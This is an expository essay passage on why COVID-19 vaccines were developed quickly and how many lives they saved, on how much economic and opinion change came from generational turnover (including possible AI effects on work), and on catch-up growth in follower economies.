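Russia registered a vaccine in August 2020, and China began giving its own vaccines to some groups that summer, before either country had results from large trials.

### Where the saved time came from

Researchers had done much of the work before the virus appeared. The coronavirus enters cells with a protein called the spike, and the main vaccines train the immune system to recognize it. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and antibodies against the later shape protect poorly. By 2017, scientists studying the related disease MERS had found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids holds it in its first shape.

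The Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna vaccines carry instructions for making the spike protein in messenger RNA (mRNA), which cells read to build proteins. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a modification that reduces the inflammation caused by injected mRNA. The German company CureVac left out this modification, and its vaccine prevented only about 47 percent of cases in 2021, compared with about 95 percent for the other two. New variants and a lower dose may explain part of the gap.

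The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked six companies what they had done differently. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), all six relied on earlier experience with the same type of vaccine. One could draw on more than ten earlier animal safety studies. None had to grow the virus itself, a slow and dangerous process.

Companies also overlapped the stages of testing. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group, phase 2 trials look at doses and immune responses in more people, and phase 3 trials test whether the vaccine prevents disease, in this case among tens of thousands of people. One company told the auditors that reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3 would normally take six months, but took three weeks this time. Every company still tested its vaccine on a few people before giving it to many, and the time saved came mostly from shorter waits between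 steps.

Factories started production while the trials were running, so the first Americans outside a trial received a dose three days after the authorization. The fourth saving came from the pandemic itself. A phase 3 trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill, so its length depends on how fast the disease is spreading:

months needed = cases needed / (people on placebo × share who fall ill each month)

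Vaccine trials finish faster when a disease is spreading widely. A trial that needs 160 cases and has 20,000 people on placebo, an injection without vaccine, takes two months if 0.4 percent of them fall ill each month, but 16 months if 0.05 percent do. Pfizer's trial reached 170 cases by mid-November 2020, during a surge. Of these, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent, of cases. Work on a vaccine against SARS, another coronavirus, stalled after 2003 because the disease disappeared.

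These savings overlap, so nobody can divide the total exactly. The earlier science probably saved years, and the other three saved months each.

### Operation Warp Speed's contracts

In May 2020, the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. The aim was to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Officials could not know which vaccine would work, so they backed six candidates, two from each of three technologies. GAO (2021) examined the contracts in a second report.

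| Company | Technology | First order, 100 million doses | When the government paid | US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | At agreed milestones | December 2020 |
| Janssen | Harmless virus carries the spike gene | $1.0 billion | At agreed milestones | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus carries the spike gene | $1.2 billion | At agreed milestones | Never |
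| Novavax | Purified spike protein | $1.6 billion | At agreed milestones | July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Purified spike protein | $1.8 billion | At agreed milestones | Never |

Pfizer took no U.S. government money for development. The government promised only to buy 100 million doses at $19.50 each if regulators authorized the vaccine. The other five companies were paid for development as the work progressed, so the government lost that money if a candidate failed. Moderna got $12.25 a dose, plus $3 for winning authorization by the end of January 2021. As in the Second World War, the state took on risks that private firms would not.

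Pfizer finished first, which suggests that a guaranteed buyer can be enough for a rich company. It is weaker evidence that one would be enough for a small company. Moderna had never brought a product to market, and BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, had a grant from its own government.

The companies kept their patents. The defence department negotiated the right to have another manufacturer make a company's vaccine if, for example, the company abandoned it or went bankrupt, but not if it raised the price. Pfizer, which refused even this clause, earned about $37 billion from its vaccine in 2021. By March of that year, the government had committed at least $20 billion, about 1 percent of the cost of the relief law Congress had passed a year earlier.

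### Paying for doses that may be thrown away

A hypothetical example shows why it made sense to pay for vaccines that might fail. A government orders $1.5 billion worth of doses from each of six companies before any trial has finished. Each vaccine has a 1 in 4 chance of working. Ordering early lets vaccination start three months sooner, and each month gained saves 20,000 lives. The government would have bought the doses that work anyway, so the money spent on them is not wasted.

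- Expected cost of useless doses: 6 × 0.75 × $1.5 billion = $6.75 billion
- Chance that at least one vaccine works: 1 − 0.75^6 = 82 percent
- Expected lives saved: 0.82 × 3 × 20,000 = about 49,000
- Cost per life saved: about $137,000

Economists estimate the value of a life from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or the extra pay they accept to slightly increase it. *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a study in which the average value for an American was $7.2 million. By that standard, the early order was well worth its cost.

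The example assumes that the vaccines fail independently, but all six targeted the spike, so a problem with the spike could have made them all fail. If they either all worked or all failed, the chance of success would fall to 25 percent and the cost per life saved would rise to $450,000, which is still cheap. A company, however, would lose $1.5 billion three times out of four, and the lives saved do not appear in its accounts, so it would wait for the results.

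### What stayed slow

Production could not start at full speed. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna were due to deliver by the end of March. Manufacturers waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Few plants could fill vials, and trained staff were so scarce that the defence department lent 16 people as quality inspectors. In Baltimore, a contractor making both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines mixed up their ingredients and ruined about 15 million doses.

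Distribution between countries was worse. The table covers the year to December 8, 2021 and leaves out China and booster doses. Its figures come from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), with the first two columns calculated from the paper's totals.

| Countries by income | Share of people | Share of doses | Fully vaccinated | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people |
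|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19% | 31% | 69% | 66 |
| Upper middle | 18% | 23% | 50% | 37 |
| Lower middle | 52% | 45% | 30% | 22 |
| Low | 10% | 1% | 4% | 3 |

International agencies had set up COVAX, a joint purchasing scheme, to prevent this. It aimed to vaccinate 20 percent of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, but 41 countries were still below that level at the end of the year studied. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, manufacturers delivered late, and India stopped exporting vaccine during its own wave that spring. Some doses arrived close to their expiry date. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, most of them after the deadliest waves.

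Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting the COVAX target would have saved about 157,000 more lives, and that meeting the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 percent of people in every country would have saved about 599,000 more. A study described by CIDRAP estimates that sharing doses equally would have saved about 600,000 more lives in the first eight months alone, raising the total from 2.4 million to 3.03 million. Equal sharing compares less well if the aim is to maximize the monetary value of the lives saved, because the study values a life at $9.4 million in Switzerland and $60,000 in Afghanistan. This gap is a reason not to use such values to decide who gets a vaccine.

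Public trust in the vaccines did not grow any faster either. American officials expected to have enough doses for every adult by the end of May 2021, but by July about a third of adults had not received one. The health research group KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022.

### How many lives the vaccines saved

Estimates of the lives saved worldwide range from 2.5 million to 19.8 million. Watson's team, at Imperial College London, reached the higher figure in three steps:

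1. They fitted a model of the epidemic to the deaths in each of 185 countries, which showed how fast the virus must have been spreading at each point.
2. They ran the model again with the same rate of spread but no vaccines.
3. They subtracted the deaths in the first run from those in the second.

In 2022, Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the first year, based on officially reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, which include those that doctors never recorded as COVID-19. They assumed that an infection was equally dangerous at a given age in every country. They based vaccine effectiveness on the types each country used and assumed less protection against the delta variant. Assuming a higher fatality rate would have raised the estimates.

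An assumption in step 2 inflates the figure most. Without vaccines, people would have stayed at home more and governments would have kept restrictions for longer. By the team's estimates, high-income countries would have lost nearly 0.9 percent of their people by December 2021, compared with an actual 0.2 percent. It is hard to believe they would have let that happen.

John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated in 2025 that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths from the first campaigns to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. That is one death for every 5,400 doses, according to HealthDay (2025), whereas Watson's team found one for every 280. Ioannidis has long argued from antibody surveys that the virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected than most models assume. This matters because, leaving aside the effect on transmission:

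deaths prevented = infections among vaccinated people × fatality rate without vaccine × effectiveness against death

Given a billion infections, vaccines would prevent 4 million deaths if the fatality rate were 0.5 percent and the vaccines were 80 percent effective, but 1.2 million if those figures were 0.2 and 60 percent. Either pair of assumptions could be reasonable for a mixed population, because the fatality rate varies enormously with age. In Ioannidis's estimate, about 90 percent of the lives saved were those of people aged 60 or over.

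The estimates also cover different periods, but that does not explain the gap, because the lower one covers nearly four years and the higher one only the first year. Ioannidis's total looks low next to the roughly 1.6 million lives that a World Health Organization study found were saved in its European region alone by March 2023. The true figure is probably between the lower and higher estimates. Even 2.5 million lives saved would be a large return on the money spent.

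### Testing, schools and data

Governments did much worse with tasks they had not prepared for. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits, and for weeks most laboratories could not test for the virus. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea had changed its rules to allow emergency approval of tests, and it authorized its first commercial COVID-19 kit on February 4.

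Denmark reopened its primary schools in April 2020, while many American districts taught online for most of the following school year. American eighth-graders' average score on the national mathematics test fell 8 points between 2019 and 2022, the largest fall on record. Pupils who spent longer online generally lost more, but scores also fell where schools had reopened early, so closures explain only part of the decline. Almost no government used randomized trials, as scientists did for the vaccines, to find out whether closing schools slowed the virus.

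Data were poor as well. A group of journalists and volunteers spent a year compiling America's daily figures on tests and hospital patients because the federal government did not publish complete ones. Worldwide, about 40 percent of deaths in 2020 went unregistered, so Watson's team had to use modelled deaths for many countries. Britain did better because it had a single health service, whose hospitals quickly enrolled thousands of patients in a trial of treatments. By June 2020 the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest.

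Developing a vaccine took a few companies, a regulator and money, but reopening schools depended on agreement among thousands of school districts, teachers and parents, which governments could not obtain through contracts.

### Preparedness by 2026

The 100 Days Mission, a plan that came out of the pandemic, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Its main promoter is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which is financed by governments and charitable foundations and was already funding COVID-19 vaccine work in January 2020. In a statement published by allAfrica as *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*, CEPI cites an estimate that vaccines within 100 days would have saved more than 8 million lives. CEPI was seeking $2.5 billion at the time. The estimate assumes that vaccines would have been available within 100 days, not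 just designed. The United States took more than three months after the first authorization to give 148 million doses. CEPI's plan therefore includes access to factories that can make one to two billion doses.

The American government has moved the other way. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled or cut back 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, though it let some late-stage contracts finish and did not cut other uses of mRNA. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed these vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Protection against infection fades within months, but protection against severe illness lasts longer, and preventing deaths was the main benefit in every estimate above. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist in Philadelphia, told the medical journal AJMC that the decision was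 "just wrong". HHS wants to invest in whole-virus vaccines instead, but making those requires growing the virus, which mRNA vaccines avoid.

President Donald Trump, whose first administration launched Operation Warp Speed, once called the mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle", according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). His second administration cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, of which CEPI replaced $54.3 million. The administration also cut off funding to Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines. Congress had set aside $600 million for Gavi, and CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers he wanted to settle the dispute over the money.

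Attitudes to older vaccines have worsened too. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who say it is extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 58 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in 2024, almost entirely because fewer Republicans held that view. Measles vaccination among children starting school has fallen from 95 to below 93 percent. These changes followed arguments over compulsory vaccination, school closures and the COVID-19 vaccines themselves, so it is hard to say how much the speed of the vaccines' development contributed.

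Supporters of pandemic preparedness now appeal to governments' fear of attack. At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as part of national security (Sassmannshausen, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, 2026). CEPI, with RAND Europe and a university centre, had already published a study of how defence and health agencies could work together (Brown University Pandemic Center, *Report Release*, 2026). Defence budgets could pay for factories and research. But Richard Hatchett, who runs CEPI, warned that anti-vaccine sentiment could mean fewer people accept a vaccine in the next pandemic (TimesLIVE, *Vaccines are a national security issue, says global health official*, 2026).

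## How much adjustment waited for a new generation

Much of past adaptation may have depended on one generation replacing another, which governments cannot speed up as contracts and public money sped up vaccine development. On this account, young people took up new kinds of work and held new views, while most older people kept the work and views they already had. In this way, a country's employment could shift out of farming, and public opinion about working mothers could change, even though few individuals left farming or changed their views.

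The standard version of this idea comes from the demographer Norman Ryder. He argued in 1965 that societies change partly because each new cohort, or group of people born around the same time, grows up in different conditions from the one it replaces.

### The arithmetic of turnover

Suppose people work for 45 years and the workforce is spread evenly across ages. One worker in 45 then retires each year, and a young person takes their place:

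share of workers replaced = years passed / 45

Generational turnover replaces 22 percent of workers in ten years. A change that takes 45 years can therefore happen without anyone switching jobs, but if the same change takes 4.5 years, turnover replaces only 10 percent of workers. The table applies this to an economy in which 30 of every 100 workers must end up in a new kind of work. It assumes that every young person goes into the new work, so the figures in the last column are minimums.

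| Years the change takes | Workers replaced by turnover | Adults who must switch, per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 44% | 0 |
| 10 | 22% | 8 |
| 4.5 | 10% | 20 |

Real workforces are less regular. Turnover is faster where there are many young people or where workers in declining jobs retire early, but neither factor is likely to speed it up tenfold.

### The move out of farming

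Researchers measure the role of cohorts by separating the change among people who keep working from the change caused by young workers replacing retirees. In a hypothetical country, half the workers are old and half are young. Farming employs 80 percent of the old and 60 percent of the young, or 70 percent of all workers. A generation later, the old have retired and an equal number of young workers have replaced them. Farming now employs 50 percent of the former young and 30 percent of the new young, so its share has fallen by 30 points, to 40 percent. Workers present at both dates account for 5 of those points, and the replacement of retirees accounts for the other 25.

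Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, made a similar calculation for men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries. The share of these men who worked in farming fell by an average of 2.11 percent a year, but by only 0.92 percent a year within cohorts. New cohorts therefore account for 56 percent of the move out of farming. Countries differed a good deal. In Brazil, many men left farming during their working lives. Hardly any did in Indonesia, where farming shrank because the young stayed out of it.

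The 56 percent may be too high, since age itself may make it harder for older men to leave farms. Separating age from cohort requires an extra assumption, because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth. Porzio and colleagues assumed that age makes no difference in the first years of a career. Under that assumption, cohorts account for 38 percent on average, with 59 percent in rich countries and 27 percent in middle-income ones.

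Some researchers attribute the differences in farm employment between cohorts mainly to schooling. Cohorts with one more year of school than their country's trend would predict were about 10 percent less likely to farm. In Mozambique, schooling stagnated for children who reached school age during the war of independence of 1964–1975, and more of them became farmers than the trend predicted. The pattern held across school reforms and political upheavals in other countries. But wars affect children in ways other than closing schools, and the reforms alone changed schooling too little to give a precise estimate of its effect on farming.

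Schooling also had a smaller effect on the whole economy than on each cohort. When fewer people want to farm, food prices and farm wages rise, which keeps some people on the land. After allowing for this, better-educated cohorts account for about 20 percent of the move out of farming. About half of the growth in education was a response to better prospects outside farming.

In *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, Vindas Quesada (2019), working with Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman, found that new cohorts of workers account for 53 percent of the movement between farming, manufacturing and services, both in the United States from 1870 to 2010 and in 59 other countries. In the United States, new cohorts accounted for 71 percent of the movement in farming but only 36 percent in manufacturing, where a larger share came from people switching in mid-career.

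Most people who switched were young. *Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Schoellman and Hobijn, 2017), an earlier version of this work, found that half of the movement within cohorts happened by age 30 and most of it by 40. This is partly because fewer people work at older ages. Among those still working, movement slowed until age 40 or 50 and then picked up again.

The two teams disagree about schooling. Vindas Quesada and his co-authors sorted American workers into 16 groups by sex, marital status and education, and found that changes in the size of these groups explain only 16 percent of the movement between sectors. They conclude that cohorts matter mostly because switching sectors is hard. A young person can start in a growing industry, while an older one has to retrain and has fewer years left to benefit. Their four education categories could miss improvements in what schools taught,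 so this does not refute Porzio's team, and the evidence that new cohorts mattered is stronger than the evidence for why they did.

### Skills that do not carry over

Older workers have moved into some new jobs much more readily than into others. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares the jobs American men held in 1900–1940, when electricity and assembly lines changed factories, with those they held in 1980–2019, when computers and modern communications spread.

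After 1900, the occupations most common in manufacturing grew quickly, and men aged 30 to 64 moved into them almost as readily as younger men, whose response was only 21 percent larger. After 1980, pay rose quickly in the occupations that relied most on computers and communications, but employment in them did not grow faster than in other occupations until after 2000. Almost all of the growth came from men under 30. The early rise in pay suggests that employers wanted these workers two decades before there were enough of them.

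Adão and colleagues explain the difference by how far the new jobs were from the old ones. They described each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. If x is the share of one kind of task in the first job and y its share in the second, the distance between the jobs is:

distance = sum over the three kinds of task of x × ln(x / y)

The occupations that grew after 1980 were much further from the rest of the economy, in their mix of tasks, than those that grew after 1900. For example, if a labourer's work is 60 percent manual, 30 percent routine and 10 percent cognitive, and a factory hand's is 50, 40 and 10 percent, the distance between them is 0.02. If a programmer's work is 10, 20 and 70 percent, the labourer's distance from programming is 1.00.

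This evidence is limited because the researchers had no full task descriptions for 1900 and used late twentieth-century ones instead, and because two episodes are too few to rule out other causes. But moving to a factory in 1900 often meant moving to a city, and workers had less insurance against failure. Both should have made the earlier transition slower, not faster.

### Opinions and scientific theories

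Opinion polls have the same problem as employment figures. If support for a policy rises between two polls of different people, some people may have changed their minds, or younger supporters may have replaced older opponents. Panel data, which researchers collect by questioning the same people repeatedly, can help separate these two effects.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used American surveys that questioned people three times over four years. Suppose a woman answers 2 on a five-point scale in the first survey and 4 in the second. If she has really changed her mind, the best prediction for the third survey is 4. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, the best prediction is the average, 3. Their equation lets the data choose between these possibilities:

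third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers are equally informative about the later one, which suggests that people's views are settled. The closer φ is to 1, the more lasting the changes are. β measures how consistent people's answers are.

Across 183 questions on subjects such as politics, race, gender roles and churchgoing, most changes in people's answers did not last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults than older ones, and in public matters such as party membership than in private attitudes. Cohort replacement fits these results better than the idea that adults keep revising their views.

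But the method cannot detect a shift that everyone makes in the same direction, because the constant absorbs it. Views of same-sex marriage probably moved in this way. In Gallup polls, American support rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015. If adult life lasts about 60 years, turnover replaced about a third of adults in that time. Even if four in five of the new adults supported same-sex marriage and none of those who died had, support would have reached only about 52 percent, so many adults must have changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey had expected gay rights to be an exception, because political leaders changed position so visibly.

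Four years may also be too short a period. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, cites evidence from longer-running panels that attitudes do change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much.

The best-known version of the claim that change waits for a new generation comes from the physicist Max Planck, who wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this on British scientists' reactions to Darwin's theory of evolution and found that age explained less than a tenth of the differences in how readily the scientists accepted it.

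Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found better support for Planck in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 percent more, and the additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Because the deaths were early, the study could separate the loss of a leader from the ordinary ageing of a field.

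These results show that a dominant figure can discourage outsiders from entering a field, perhaps without intending to. They do not show that older scientists cannot change their minds. A rule that moved leaders out of powerful posts sooner might encourage more outsiders to enter.

### Adults who changed in mid-life

Some transformations happened too fast for generational turnover alone to bring them about. In the three years the United States took to convert to war production, turnover would have replaced only about 7 percent of workers. In China, the share of workers in farming fell from 53 to 28 percent between 2000 and 2015, while turnover replaced about a third of all workers. If two thirds of those who retired had been farmers and no young people had taken up farming, the share would still have been about 31 percent in 2015. Many young people did farm, so a large number of adults must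 have left farming.

People who changed occupations usually moved into work that was close to something they could already do, or simple enough to learn quickly. The samurai who found posts in the Meiji state had been officials before, and those who had to learn farming often failed. American war plants divided the work into small steps that newcomers could learn in weeks. Chinese migrants were mostly young, and most went into construction and factory work that needed little schooling.

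These adults also had employers ready to hire them. The Japanese government needed administrators, the American government had guaranteed war contracts, and Chinese factories were expanding. Adults changed because the jobs already existed, which is different from training people first and hoping that employers will want them.

### What retraining has achieved

Evidence on formal retraining is less encouraging, though it does not show that older people cannot learn. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied workers in Washington State who had lost their jobs at 35 or older in the early 1990s. A year at a community college raised men's later earnings by about 8 percent and women's by about 10 percent, close to what a year of school usually adds for young people. The workers who enrolled may have been more determined than those who did not, so the true effect could be smaller.

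Older workers have less time to recover the cost of retraining. Someone who gives up a year's pay to study and then earns 10 percent more needs ten years to break even, so retraining is worthwhile at 30 but not at 60. The benefit also takes time to appear. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of government employment programmes, including training, and found that the average effect was close to zero in the short run and larger two to three years after a programme ended.

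Older workers also train less when technology changes. In *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, Adão and his co-authors found that recent technologies that favour mental work strongly affected the occupations and training of younger generations, but only weakly affected those of older ones.

### If AI changes work within a few years

If artificial intelligence changed the work of 30 in 100 people within 4.5 years, at least 20 of them would have to switch in mid-career or stop working. No peacetime case in this comparison required so many adults to do this so quickly. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) warn that an AI transition could increase inequality between generations and slow productivity growth. Their earlier reasoning implies that this would be most likely if the jobs that gained from AI needed skills unlike those most workers have.

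Workers already in growing industries could lose too. In the model by Vindas Quesada and his co-authors, an unexpected acceleration sends more people into services, which lowers pay there for decades. Older service workers lose the most, because they have little time left to recover. The model describes the long move from farms to services and does not include AI, so it shows how such a loss could arise but not how likely it is.

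Past transitions may also have been slow because firms could not use a technology fully until enough people had the skills for it. A shortage of skilled workers would slow the spread of AI in the same way if AI mainly helped people do their jobs. If it did the jobs itself, firms would not have to wait for workers to learn, and AI could spread much faster than people adjusted to it.

Optimists reply that AI could also shorten the time it takes to learn new skills. If a course took three months instead of a year and raised pay by the same 10 percent, a worker would break even in two and a half years, so the course would be worth taking even at 60. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that those with two months' experience and an AI assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

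However, people can do a job well with an assistant without learning it. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse in a later exam, taken without it, than those who had practised with no chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Neither study tested people in their fifties learning a new occupation, the case that matters most here. Faster courses would also help only if employers hired the people who finished them and the new skill stayed useful for longer than the two and a half years it took to pay off.

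## Copying an existing technology versus inventing the next one

Most of the factory jobs that Japanese, South Korean and Chinese farmers moved into already existed in richer countries. Employers could buy the machines, hire people who knew how to run them and sell the goods abroad. This catch-up growth has been far faster than growth in the leading economies. Parente and Prescott (2004), in *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels*, found that the world's leading economy has always taken at least 80 years to quadruple its income per person. South Korea took 21 years from 1960. If AI drives the next transformation, the leading countries will have no more advanced economy to copy.

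### The advantages of backwardness

Gerschenkron (1962) argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* that industrializing late changes how fast and in what way a country grows. A latecomer can borrow machines and methods that others have already paid to develop, and it has few users of older machines to resist them. He therefore thought Karl Marx was only half right to say that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future.

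He summarized the differences in six propositions, which Lin (2016), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, sets out. The more backward a country is when it starts to industrialize:

1. the more suddenly its manufacturing takes off, and the faster it grows
2. the larger its factories and firms are
3. the more it favours producer goods, such as machines, over consumer goods
4. the more it holds down what households consume
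5. the more it relies on special institutions to supply capital and direct firms, and the more coercive they are
6. the less its farmers provide a growing market for industry.

The fifth proposition follows from the cost of the technology. A family could finance an early cotton mill, but not a steelworks a century later. Large banks supplied the money in Germany, and the state did in Russia, where savings were scarcer.

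The Soviet Union of the 1930s fits all six of Gerschenkron's propositions, but this is weak support for them because he developed them partly from Russian history. Countries that began catching up later fit less well. Taiwan grew through small firms, and China's reforms began with a jump in farm output.

Most poor countries did not benefit from being behind. Lin lists only 28 economies whose income per person, as a share of the American level, rose by more than 10 percentage points between 1950 and 2008. Several of them, such as Equatorial Guinea and Oman, rose because of oil. Throughout the period, more than 80 percent of countries had no more than half the American income per person.

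### Social capability

*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains why backwardness can speed growth and why it often does not. When a leading country replaces a machine, it gains only the technical progress made since it bought the old one. A follower often replaces a machine that was already out of date when it was installed. Suppose the best machines improve by 2 percent a year. A leader that replaces a 20-year-old machine raises output per worker by 49 percent. A follower whose 20-year-old machine was already 30 years behind gains 50 years of progress, or 169 percent. As the follower's machines become more modern, this gain shrinks and its growth slows.

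A country can catch up by copying existing technology only if it has what Abramovitz called social capability. This includes an educated workforce, experience in running large firms, and banks and markets that can finance them. He thought a country's growth potential was greatest when it was "technologically backward but socially advanced".

He tested the idea on output per hour worked in 16 countries from 1870 to 1979. The rank correlation between a country's productivity in 1870 and its later growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean that less productive countries always grew faster than more productive ones. The effect was weak before 1913, and the gap with the United States widened by 39 percent between 1938 and 1950. The effect became strong only after the Second World War, when large technological gaps coincided with better-educated workers and open markets. Pritchett (1997) likewise found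 as much convergence among today's rich countries in the 34 years after 1960 as in the 90 years before.

Abramovitz acknowledged that the test was biased because all 16 countries in it had become rich. In 1988 the economist J. Bradford De Long instead chose countries that had been fairly rich in 1870, including Argentina, Chile and Portugal, and found little sign of convergence.

Abramovitz also admitted that nobody knew how to measure social capability. If researchers can recognize it only after a country has grown, it cannot explain the growth. Schooling, by contrast, can be measured in advance. *Innovation, Competitiveness, and Growth* puts South Korean education in the 1960s close to the level expected of a country twice as rich. But the economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1993 that the Philippines had similar income and schooling in 1960, and more of its young people were at university.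 From then until 1988, income per person grew 1.8 percent a year in the Philippines and 6.2 percent in South Korea. Schooling may be necessary for catching up, but it does not predict which countries will succeed.

Parente and Prescott attribute the difference to the restrictions some countries place on the technology and working practices that firms may use. In their model, every country has access to the same knowledge, and a late starter narrows the gap only if it removes some of these restrictions. The model reproduces Japan's rise from 25 to 50 percent of American income between 1957 and 1969 only if capital has a weight of 0.55 to 0.65, about twice the usual figure. They justify this weight by including skills and know-how, which national accounts mostly leave out, in capital.

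### Why the best institutions change

Protection and directed credit can help a country copy technology and later prevent it from inventing any. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, explain this by what managers contribute. Established managers can invest more, which helps most when a firm is copying. Invention depends more on finding the ablest managers, so badly run firms have to fail and new ones have to be able to enter. In a simplified version of their model:

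new technology level = project size × (0.3 + skill × present level)

In this invented example, levels are shares of the frontier, and any firm can reach 0.3 by copying. Established managers have a project size of 1 and a skill of 0.6, while newcomers chosen for their ability have a project size of 0.8 and a skill of 0.9.

| Country's present level | New level with established managers | New level with selected newcomers |
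|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 38% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 78% | 82% |

With these numbers, a government should favour established firms until the country is halfway to the frontier, and then open the market. If it never opens the market, the country stops at 75 percent of the frontier instead of 86 percent, even if the frontier does not advance.

Governments may not make the switch in time. In a working paper with the same title, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002) add that firms that benefit from protection can bribe politicians to keep it. Their model shows how a country could get stuck, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. South Korea kept its conglomerates, yet by Lin's figures its income rose from 22 percent of the American level in 1980 to 63 percent in 2008. However, those conglomerates had to compete with one another and sell abroad.

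### Faster starts and sudden slowdowns

Late starters have usually caught up faster than early ones. Parente and Prescott measured how long 56 countries took to go from 10 to 20 percent of the 1985 American income level. The median was 45 years for countries that reached the 10 percent mark before 1950, and 15 years for those that reached it later. The sample excludes countries that were still below 10 percent in 1965, so these figures describe only those that had started by then.

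New technology reaches follower countries sooner than it used to. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies after their invention. The average lag was 45 years, but it was more than a century for steam and motor ships and less than two decades for personal computers. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries were adopting technologies sooner than before but still using them much less than rich countries did, so shorter lags alone have not closed the income gap.

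Catch-up growth also has a limit. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) models a follower that improves more slowly as it nears the frontier, until it grows only as fast as the leader. Suppose the leader grows 2 percent a year, and the follower grows by 1 percent divided by its share of the leader's level. The follower grows 10 percent a year at a tenth of that level and 4 percent at a quarter. At half, it grows 2 percent and stops catching up. Better schools or safer property rights might raise the 1 percent to 1.5, which would let the country reach three quarters of the leader's level, but it would still grow at only 2 percent once there.

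Many countries slow down long before they reach such a limit. Statisticians call the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones regression to the mean. William Easterly, Michael Kremer, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next was only 0.1 to 0.3. A forecaster who knew nothing else would predict:

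expected growth = world average + correlation × (past growth − world average)

With a world average of 2 percent and a correlation of 0.3, the forecast for a country that has been growing 7 percent a year is 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 percent.

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Pritchett and Summers reported that episodes of growth above 6 percent typically lasted about nine years, after which growth fell to around the world average. They warned that China might slow abruptly. Its growth has slowed, but GDP per person still grew 5.1 percent in 2025, according to official figures. South Korea and Taiwan also kept growing fast for about three decades, so the pattern has important exceptions.

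| Income per person as a share of the American level (Lin) | 1950 | 1980 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20% | 72% | 73% |
| France | 54% | 79% | 71% |
| Germany | 41% | 76% | 67% |
| Malaysia | 16% | 20% | 33% |
| Thailand | 9% | 14% | 28% |

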